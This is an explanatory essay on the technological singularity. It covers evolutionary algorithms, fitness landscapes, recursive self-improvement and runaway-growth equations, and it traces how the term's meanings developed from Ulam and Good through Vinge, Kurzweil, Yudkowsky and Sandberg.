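# The technological singularity: what the term has meant, and whether evolutionary self-optimisation of machines leads to it

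## What evolutionary self-optimisation is and what a runaway would be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, especially machine intelligence, improves so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2010) sorts the different claims made about it into three main groups: accelerating change, a prediction horizon beyond which nobody can foresee events, and an intelligence explosion in which intelligent machines design better ones.

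Evolutionary self-optimisation is the repeated variation, testing and selection of machines or programs, sometimes including the program that makes the variations. One argument for a singularity compares this process to biological evolution, which produced eyes, wings and human brains without a designer, through repeated small changes and the survival of the better ones. Machines can go through the same cycle much faster. If the machines from one round are also better at running the next, the argument goes, each improvement will help produce the next.

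### Variation, inheritance and selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring tend to share their parents' advantages. Darwin's example was a wolf with unusually long legs, which runs faster, catches more prey and leaves more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, and over many generations the trait spreads through the population. Dog and pigeon breeders get the same effect on purpose by choosing which animals mate.

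Selection does not guarantee progress, or even change. Some populations meet all of Lewontin's conditions and stay as they are, because selection holds a mixture of types in balance. Darwin used this to explain why certain plant species keep two forms of flower. So anyone who argues from evolution to ever-better machines has to explain what selection would push the machines towards and why that push would continue.

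### A small evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer procedure that keeps a population of candidate solutions, alters them, and retains those that score best. The test that does the scoring is the fitness function. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives the simplest version, the (1+1) EA, which keeps only one candidate at a time. Take a string of eight binary digits, and let its fitness be the number of 1s in it, a function that theorists call OneMax. The procedure then goes as follows:

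1. Start from a random string.
2. Copy it, flipping each digit with a probability of one in eight.
3. Score the copy. If it scores at least as well as the original, it takes the original's place. If not, throw it away.
4. Go back to step 2.

A run might begin like this:

| Current string | Score | Altered copy | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101000 | 3 | 01101010 | 4 | keep the copy |
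| 01101010 | 4 | 01001010 | 3 | discard the copy |
| 01101010 | 4 | 11101010 | 5 | keep the copy |

The flipping supplies variation, the copying supplies inheritance, and step 3 is selection. The run eventually reaches 11111111, but the last steps are slow. With five 0s left, about one copy in four flips a single 0 to a 1 and changes nothing else. With one 0 left, about one copy in twenty does. *Standard Steady State Genetic Algorithms Can Hillclimb Faster than Mutation-only Evolutionary Algorithms* (2017) treats it as typical of optimisation that improvements become harder to find as the search nears the best solution.

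Even so, keeping partial successes works much better than guessing. In the 1980s the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that started with 28 random characters and evolved them into a line from *Hamlet*. There are about 10^40 strings of that length, so blind guessing would have taken far longer than the age of the universe. A published run took 43 generations. Dawkins also pointed out that the program was artificial because it scored each string by its resemblance to the finished line. The fitness function therefore contained the answer from the start, whereas nature has no such target.

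Modern systems follow the same outline with a much better source of variation. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop as applied to a form of encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting them. A person writes the instructions, initial code and an evaluator, which is the fitness function. The system samples earlier programs and prompts, and the language model proposes changes. The evaluator scores the results, and only correct, top-ranking programs go back into the pool.

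### The fitness landscape

A fitness landscape is a map of every possible design, in which designs that differ by one small change are neighbours and each design's height is its score. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the biologists Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright in the early 1930s. OneMax has an easy landscape, a single hill with at least one step up from every point below the summit.

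Other landscapes have many hills. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* defines a local peak as a genotype whose single-mutation neighbours all have lower fitness. A search that takes only single steps gets stuck there, however low the peak. If 00000000 scored 9 in the example above, 11111111 would still score 8 and all its neighbours 7. To get from 11111111 to 00000000, the algorithm would have to flip all eight digits in one copy, which happens about once in 17 million tries. With a hundred digits, the chance would be one in 10^200.

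Interaction between the parts makes a landscape rugged. Parks and colleagues explain that the landscape is smooth, and evolution climbs it predictably, when each mutation adds its own fixed benefit. If a mutation helps in one genetic background and harms in another, there can be many peaks, and populations can get trapped on the low ones. The theorist Stuart Kauffman built a model with adjustable ruggedness, in which each of N sites in a genome affects fitness in a way that depends on K other sites. The landscape has one peak when K is zero. When K is at its maximum, the heights are effectively random, so knowing that one design is good doesn't help predict whether its neighbours are.

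Populations in nature sometimes leave a low peak through chance, through division into separate groups, or because a changing environment alters the landscape. AlphaEvolve imitates some of this by keeping a variety of programs, for example in semi-separate "islands". Its language model can also rewrite many lines at once. A good programmer may be able to move in one step between designs that are many random mutations apart, so a peak that traps one searcher need not trap another. This is one way a better searcher could find better designs as well as work faster, which matters for the singularity argument.

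### Better products, better searchers, and people with better tools

When AlphaEvolve searches for better encryption code, it improves the code but not itself. Most evolutionary computing works this way, and produces a better product without making the next search faster.

Recursive self-improvement occurs when a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot learning to grasp. The robot can become more skilled while the procedure that turns practice into skill stays fixed, and the term applies only if the robot also revises that procedure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that the literature blurs this distinction by using "self-improving" for both a model that fixes an error in its draft and an agent that rewrites its own codebase.

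*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) turns the distinction into tests. If J is measured performance, a learner L has improved its behaviour when its new version L′ satisfies J(L′) > J(L). A training procedure P′ is better than P if J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)) when both start from the same learner L₀ with the same resources. The hardest test concerns the improver, the part that turns a record of failures into a new procedure. Its revised version must do better than its parent. The experimenters then repeat the revision from the same parent but withhold what the improver had learned about making repairs. If the result is just as good, that knowledge contributed nothing.

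Some cases fall in between. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used AlphaEvolve mainly to evolve programs that then searched for mathematical objects. This produced better search programs, but each was specialised for one problem, and AlphaEvolve did not modify itself.

Ordinarily, people improve machines with the help of machines. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include this, as AI facilitating its own research and development, which leads to better AI that helps even more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computers together, and that no single program has to rewrite itself. It sensibly adds that a rising share of AI in the work is not enough to show such a loop, because the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for making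 further ones. If a laboratory's AI writes all the code but the rate of progress stays the same, the laboratory has saved labour without starting a runaway.

A system that improves its own ability to improve may accelerate, but it can also slow down if each gain helps only a little in finding the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on which improvement within a fixed framework brings diminishing returns, while improving the ability to improve starts a "potentially unbounded" feedback loop.

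### Runaway growth

How much each gain helps is what the following equation captures. Sandberg takes it from work by the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen on the growth of knowledge:

dX/dt = gX^φ

X is the amount of knowledge, or whatever capability is growing, and dX/dt is how fast it grows. The constant g sets the overall pace, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the present level feeds back into growth. At φ = 0 there is no feedback, and X rises by the same amount each year. At φ = 1, doubling X doubles the speed of growth.

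With g = 1 and X starting at 1, the doublings take these times:

| φ | First doubling | Second | Third | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | X grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | exponential growth |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | X becomes infinite at time 1 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. Growth is runaway if each doubling takes less time than the last, which in this equation requires φ above 1. The doubling times then shrink by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A φ of 1.1 is enough, although X then takes until time 10 to become infinite. The φ = 0.5 row has feedback, since more knowledge means faster growth in absolute terms, but no runaway.

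Growth can also run away without reaching infinity in finite time. Sandberg discusses a variant in which dX/dt = (1 + log X)X. The first two doublings take 0.53 and 0.34 time units, and later ones are shorter still, yet X is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm makes X reach infinity in finite time.

No real quantity becomes infinite. Growth uses matter, energy and space, and even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume that increases only as the cube of time. Knowledge is less obviously limited, but a finite region can store only a finite amount of information, and the supply of useful facts may also be finite. In that case growth would follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, fast at first and then levelling off. Hakenes and Irmen concluded from the impossibility of infinite knowledge that φ cannot exceed 1. Sandberg objects that a model can be accurate for a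 period and then stop applying. Physicists similarly treat infinities in theories of gravity as signs of where the theory stops applying.

The best-known example is human population growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois assumed that people become more productive as their numbers grow, because they communicate and cooperate. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over some two thousand years, and the fit corresponds to a φ of about 2. The curve went to infinity on November 13, 2026, as DeGeurin recounts in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not believe in the infinity and used the equation to make a point. Population left the curve around 1970 according to Sandberg, or around 1993 according to IBTimes UK's *'Another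 Doomsday?'* (2026), because birth rates fell, which the equation did not allow for. It is now about 8.3 billion.

A good fit to the past, even a very long past, does not show that a runaway will continue. If a model predicts infinite growth at a certain date, this is best read as a warning that growth must change its character before then. The equation does not show whether that change will come early and gently or after several more doublings. Such models also show that small differences in feedback can greatly change the outcome. Sandberg's firmest conclusion is that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. He found hardly any models of how an intelligence explosion in particular would work.

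A claim that AI is accelerating also means little unless we know the scale on which X is measured. Intelligence, unlike computing speed, has no natural units. If a program's speed doubles at regular intervals, a test score that rises with the logarithm of speed goes up by the same amount in each interval. One researcher could therefore report exponential growth and another linear growth for the same program.

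### What the inference from evolution to singularity needs

Three conditions have to hold together.

The first condition is that the search must reach general capability. X has to mean something like the ability to solve new problems, including how to build better AI. A process that perfects encryption code, or stops improving at a low peak, can succeed completely without meeting this condition. Biological evolution once produced general intelligence, so selection can do it, but it may not do it with the tests and computers people have.

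The second condition is that gains must speed up further search, which means that φ in the equation must be above zero. A better product meets this condition only if it is also better at searching, or is a better tool for the people who search.

Third, the search must speed up faster than improvements become harder to find. Suppose a machine of capability X searches X^a times as fast as the original machine, while each further 1 per cent improvement takes X^b times as many trials. Then φ = 1 + a − b, and growth runs away only if a is larger than b. If each doubling of capability doubles both the speed of search and the number of trials needed, capability grows exponentially. If it doubles the speed but quadruples the trials, capability grows linearly.

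Testing and computing power can limit a runaway even when the machine proposes very good ideas. If a cycle takes one day to think up a design and one day to test it, a machine that thinks a hundred times faster cuts the cycle from two days to just over one. Even faster thinking cannot bring it below one day unless the machine also finds a quicker test that is as reliable. Running many tests side by side helps, but it takes more computing power. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, each evaluator had a fixed amount of time, so the computing time spent on evaluation rose in proportion to the number of calls to the language model.

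## How the word singularity came to be applied to technology, 1958 to 1993

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where an equation stops giving usable results, often because a quantity approaches infinity, as X does in the growth equation when φ is above 1. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry, all the mass there is in theory squeezed into an infinitesimal volume, and gravity close to it approaches infinity. Writers on technology borrowed the word from both fields for different purposes.

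### Forerunners without the word

The worry that machines might overtake people is older than computers. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, bred by people and developing much faster than animals or plants. He expected the machines to become our masters and, perhaps half in jest, recommended destroying them all.

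Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion further back, to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. He can do so because he understands the term broadly, as an acceleration of knowledge that need not take place in machines. In *Back to the Future*, Prasad writes that such an explosion requires a large number of beliefs to become much more likely to be true within a fairly short time. His model is Condorcet's jury theorem. If the members of a group judge independently, and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. When each member is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101.

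This is a good model of how a crowd can know more than its members, but on its own it lacks the feedback that a runaway needs. After the first 101 voters, any number of additional voters can add only two percentage points, and a correct verdict does not bring in more voters.

### Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann

The earliest use of the word that later writers on the subject cite is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who created much of game theory and worked on early electronic computers. After he died on February 8, 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long tribute for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity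 in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

Ulam writes only this one sentence on the subject. He doesn't date the conversation or put the words in quotation marks, so "singularity" may have been von Neumann's word or his own. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a draft to Robert Oppenheimer on December 30, 1957, saying he had written it in haste to meet a deadline. Oppenheimer was a physicist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor. The draft already contained the sentence in its final wording, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word of the article. The surviving record is therefore a friend's recollection, written down more than ten months after von Neumann's death.

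Just before this sentence, Ulam reports von Neumann's fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and that people's interests might turn to entirely different things. The passage is about a change in human life and doesn't mention machines with minds, although von Neumann spent part of his last years on a theory of automata, which Ulam describes a few pages later.

"Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function takes almost every possible value infinitely often, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. If either man meant the phrase technically, it would suit an unpredictable future better than a growth curve that rises ever more steeply. But "essential" is also an ordinary adjective, and one remembered sentence isn't enough to tell which was meant. Later summaries have made the remark more definite than it was. Prasad, for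 example, writes that von Neumann claimed progress was approaching a "mathematical singularity", but Ulam did not use the word "mathematical".

### The population curve of 1960

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their doomsday curve in *Science* in November 1960. It contains the one literal singularity in this history, a point where an equation fitted to real data goes to infinity, and their article used the word for it. Most population models of the time assumed that crowding slows growth. Theirs had the form of the growth equation dX/dt = gX^φ, with population as X and φ at about 2, so when the population doubles, its percentage growth rate doubles too. The fitted curve is a hyperbola:

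N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people, t is the year, and 2026.87 is the date when the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining. In 1927, with a hundred years to go, the next doubling would take about fifty years, and the one after that about twenty-five.

The 24 estimates of past population lay close to the curve, with a typical deviation of 7 per cent. The date looked exact, but its margin of error was five and a half years either way. The three researchers used it in their title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls a "public-relations masterpiece". They pointed out that the formula failed in the distant past as well, because running the curve backwards gave a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe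 existed.

To stay on the curve, the population had to grow by 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3 per cent in 1994 and 14 per cent in 2020. Growth slowed instead, and a summary of Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the slowdown to the 1960s. The total population fell below the curve later because it had been above it. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, finds the population still ahead in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure from the curve at around 2000. Much of the disagreement over when the curve failed probably arises because the growth rate fell below what the curve required well before the total fell below the curve. At the start of 2026 the curve gave a population of about 205 billion, some 25 times the real number.

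The equation does not involve computers and was meant to support the case for controlling population growth. Alexander connects it with technology by assuming that more people produce more inventions, which support more people. On that reading, slower population growth cancelled the singularity by reducing the supply of new researchers, and AI might restore the loop if money could buy artificial researchers.

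### Good's "intelligence explosion"

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote about self-improving machines in the mid-1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) used the term "intelligence explosion", which is still in use, for what would follow once machines could design machines better than any human could. He did not call it a singularity. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. His paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

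"Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965) introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" for a chain reaction in which machines design better machines, though most of the paper is about more technical matters, such as how a machine could represent meaning and recall information. Ulam's 1958 sentence about a "singularity" describes a break in history and gives no cause beyond progress in general. Nobody seems to have connected the two ideas in print for almost two decades after the 1965 paper.

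### Vinge's black hole

Vernor Vinge, who did join them, taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first saying "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that soon after machines reached human intelligence, people would no longer provide the creative impetus, and the results would be in some sense unknowable.

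Vinge used the word in a 900-word column for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which is still the dictionary's earliest example of its technological sense. He predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge also wrote science fiction, and he offered the genre as evidence. He thought its writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. In his view, an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

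The comparison is a little loose as physics. The Long Now Foundation distinguishes the singularity at the centre of a black hole from the event horizon, where light and everything else disappear from our universe. The horizon keeps an outside observer from seeing in, so "event horizon" would have been the more exact term for a limit on foresight. But the known laws break down at the singularity itself, and Vinge wanted that part of the comparison too. In a talk more than twenty years later, Vinge (2005) explained that he had taken from mathematics the idea of a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Neither idea requires anything to become infinite, so Vinge's singularity has little in common with von Foerster's curve except the word.

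Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) does not show the transition itself. Its characters have skipped over long stretches of time in stasis, and they emerge to find the rest of humankind gone. None of them saw what happened, and they argue about whether people died out or turned into something greater. This let Vinge write about the far future without describing minds he believed he could not imagine.

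By the end of the 1980s the word was already moving back towards Ulam's sense. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, a character attributes the singularity to "Vernor and Vinge" (meaning Vernor Vinge) and describes it as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up will overwhelm people. The passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes doesn't mention greater-than-human intelligence, which was the essential part of Vinge's idea.

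### The 1993 paper

At the end of March 1993, NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held a two-day symposium on speculative technology in Westlake, Ohio. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told the audience that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways this could happen:

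1. Someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of computers over the preceding decades. A friend had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

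Vinge thought "intelligence amplification", in which people and machines work as one, was very likely an easier route to the singularity than AI in the ordinary sense, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. His suggested projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers. He also thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

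Vinge quoted both von Neumann and Good in the paper and thought each had missed something. Von Neumann seemed to him to mean normal progress, which Vinge argued would, without superhuman minds, produce only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Good had understood the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. The 1993 definition combines Ulam's word with Good's mechanism. To suggest how fast the change might be, Vinge compared it with the way human thought already outpaces natural selection.

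Vinge also offered a reason why nobody could see past the singularity. A human mind running at high speed would be only "weak superhumanity", while "strong superhumanity" would differ in kind. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, at any speed, would ever add up to one human insight. If the gap between us and our successors is like that, better forecasting won't help. This is the least secure part of the paper, because a measured trend supports the dates, but Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what comes afterwards, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

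NASA's *Vision-21* (1993) records a panel discussion in which someone asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that it couldn't, if designing something means understanding it as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But he said software developers were starting to work differently. They could let their existing tools generate partial solutions, cull these with other tools and their own gut feeling, and do more of whatever worked. He said the makers would not understand the final creature, just as parents don't fully understand their children. Vinge was describing variation and selection, with human judgement as part of the fitness function.

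### What would be seen if no singularity came

Vinge described how the singularity might fail to happen. One possibility was that machines cannot think, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued. Another was that brains are far more powerful than they seem. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed, and that the computers of the day might therefore be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

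If either were true, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. Each generation of chips takes more design work than the last, and engineers would be unable to automate that work. People would be left with very powerful computers that they could not improve further and that never "woke up". He thought this would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted much the same in 1969, though he allowed that a greater-than-human intelligence would upset his prediction.

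In 2005 the levelling off was still a scenario for the future. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, listed more signs to watch for, including enormous failed software projects and programs that grew more bloated for less and less benefit. He also proposed a mock counterpart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Under Vinge's law, the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would yield at most linear gains in software.

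## How the word acquired competing meanings, 1993 to 2026

Vinge had defined the singularity by the arrival of minds greater than ours. Over the next twenty years, several groups adopted the word, and most changed its meaning.

### The Extropians and the moment of fastest progress

Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Its readers, the Extropians, were enthusiastic about AI, life extension, space development and cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. In 1991 Mark Potts, an Extropian, coined "Singularitarian" for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity.

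The Extropians used "singularity" for the time when technology improves fastest. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Krieger, Forste and colleagues reason that progress has always fed on itself, because population and invention increase each other. Physical limits such as the speed of light must eventually slow this down, so they conclude that the rate of progress must peak at some point. They call this peak "singular" because it happens only once.

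Sandberg matches this kind of singularity to the logistic curve, on which knowledge grows fastest when half of everything knowable is known. The singularity is that point, so as much remains to be discovered after it as was discovered before it. This does not require runaway growth. Each doubling of knowledge takes longer than the last, from the start of the curve.

The FAQ notes that Vinge meant something else by the singularity, a point beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. It argues that this point should keep receding, like a horizon, as people move forward. The objection is fair if rapid change alone limits prediction. It is weaker against Vinge's own argument, in which the limit comes from a particular event, the arrival of minds that we cannot follow.

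The most common guess among Extropians was that the singularity would begin around 2035. The calculation behind such dates compared the brain's raw processing power with that of a 1998 computer. For the cost of one engineer, an employer could buy about a hundred personal computers, which together had roughly a 50,000th of a human brain's power. Computing power per dollar was doubling every two years, so sixteen doublings, or 32 years, would close the gap. This estimates when employers could afford the hardware, but doesn't show that anyone will know how to make it think, or when progress will peak.

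### Kurzweil's bestseller

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a general audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The book predicted human-level AI in about 2029 and the merging of humans and computers in about 2045, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Kurzweil had put a summary of the argument on the web by February 2001, when J. R. Molloy (2001) copied it to a mailing list under the heading *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*. In it Kurzweil defines the singularity as technological change so fast and deep that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He says it "has many faces" and draws on all three of the main meanings. He derives exponential growth from a law that he believes governs every evolutionary process. He also describes an intelligence explosion, in which a thousand scientists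 who think a thousand times faster than today's make themselves more intelligent, until they think a million times faster and make a century of progress in an hour.

Kurzweil accepts the prediction horizon only for people as they are now. He writes that the growth rate stays finite and that the curve merely looks vertical to unenhanced humans. He expects humans to become much smarter as they merge with their machines. In the 1980s he found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, but after twenty years of thinking about it he felt that he could. He predicted that by 2100 nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence.

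In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, by contrast, Vinge (2005) treated the exponential improvement of computers as a background condition. He still saw the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans.

### The Singularity Institute and the three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to hasten the singularity, but within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to making AI "friendly". The institute defined the singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which is close to Vinge's meaning but leaves out the horizon.

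In 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel among the founders. The institute, called MIRI since 2013, kept an archive of the talks given from 2006 to 2012. The annual meetings brought together speakers who used the word in different ways.

Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people were mashing distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a more ambitious strong claim. The second school, which he called "Event Horizon", corresponds to the prediction horizon.

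| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Prediction horizon | Minds that improve on human intelligence will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist | Vinge |
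| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones, which creates a feedback loop | The loop surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another. Faster technology would bring greater-than-human minds sooner, and such minds would make technology faster and the future stranger.

The strong claims conflict. If someone extends Moore's law to predict what computers will do in 2099, and greater-than-human AI arrives well before then, the forecast depends on the decisions of minds that the second school considers unpredictable. The third school would expect the forecast to be much too slow, because the trend comes from years in which human brains designed the chips. The second and third schools also conflict, though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out. Anyone who expects AI to surge to the physical limits is predicting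 life beyond the horizon, which the second school considers unpredictable.

Yudkowsky illustrated the horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where it will move, a person would have to play as well as it does. But the example doesn't show total unpredictability, because a weak player who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win.

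Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. The outcome depends on whether each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement starts a chain of about ten in total, and then the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first brings more than a hundred improvements. Even then, growth is no faster than exponential if every round takes the same time. Yudkowsky expected a sudden surge because he also assumed that research would speed up from the pace of neurons to that of transistors.

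He dismissed the Extropian definition, the moment of fastest progress, because it contained no argument. He asked why that moment would be interesting and what would follow from reaching it. He said the prediction horizon was the original meaning because Vinge had coined the word, but Ulam's obituary of von Neumann had used it 25 years before Vinge's column.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Three years later Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings in the literature. One can tell from each definition whether it involves evolution or self-improvement, although he did not sort them that way.

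| Meaning | Proponents | Does it require evolution or self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | No. The growth could have other causes, though Kurzweil attributes it to evolution |
| Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of more | Gary Flake | Yes, self-improvement of technology as a whole, which can include human engineers |
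| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes, self-improvement by the intelligent systems |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | No. People could build it without any loop |
| Prediction horizon | Vernor Vinge | No. Rapid change or superhuman minds from any source would be enough |
| Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a global superorganism | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | Not necessarily. Evolution caused the biological examples, but deliberate organisation might cause others |
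| Complexity disaster: growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, ending in a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | No, though the payoffs must grow with complexity |
| Inflexion point: the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | The Extropian FAQ, Theodore Modis | No |
| Infinite progress: the rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Few if any; perhaps the physicist Frank Tipler | No. The definition describes a curve and leaves its cause open |

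Only two of the nine meanings, the intelligence explosion and self-improving technology, require self-improvement, and none requires evolution. An argument that machines will vary, test and select their own successors therefore bears directly on those two, but supports the other seven only with extra premises.

Superintelligence, for instance, could arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg turns a sketch by Yudkowsky into a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. People are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence far below their own, so for a long time they see little progress. Then the machines cross the narrow human range and keep going, which looks like an explosion even though the pace hasn't changed.

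People who agree on one of the nine meanings may still picture different things. Sandberg points out that a singularity might involve one small group or the whole economy, and might happen on the timescale of computers or of history. Writers also disagree about whether it is an event or a long process.

### The charge of religion

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod called the singularity "the rapture for nerds", after the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven and leave sinners behind. The science journalist John Horgan took up the phrase in *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), writing that the singularity was a religious rather than a scientific vision, and that scientists and engineers should work on poverty, disease and environmental damage instead of indulging escapist fantasies.

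He could draw on things believers had said and done. Kurzweil predicted that superhuman intelligences would seem to biological people like "transcendent servants", and many Extropians had arranged to have their bodies frozen. Yudkowsky had also written a set of "Singularitarian Principles" in 2000, and "Singularitarian" came to mean a person who actively works to bring the singularity about.

Those principles described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event. In 2007 Yudkowsky mocked the charge as a fourth meaning of the word, "Apocalyptism". He said people invent it after reading a blog post about a newspaper article and missing all three theses. Kurzweil replied that his predictions rested on data showing a long exponential rise in computing power, and that his critics wrongly assumed change was linear.

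Horgan's comparison may explain why some people want to believe in a singularity, but wanting to believe it doesn't make it false. His criticism is strongest against promises of immortality, because records of computer speed are poor evidence for them. It does little to weaken Good's argument about machines designing machines, which people can assess without sharing Kurzweil's hopes. Vinge also expected a singularity but took no comfort in it, because he thought it would end the human era.

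### Why researchers drew back from the word

Singularity University, co-founded by Kurzweil, opened at a NASA site in California in 2009. It offered courses to business and government leaders on "accelerating technologies", from robotics and biotechnology to energy, entrepreneurship and design. Self-improving machines were a small part of this very broad view of accelerating change.

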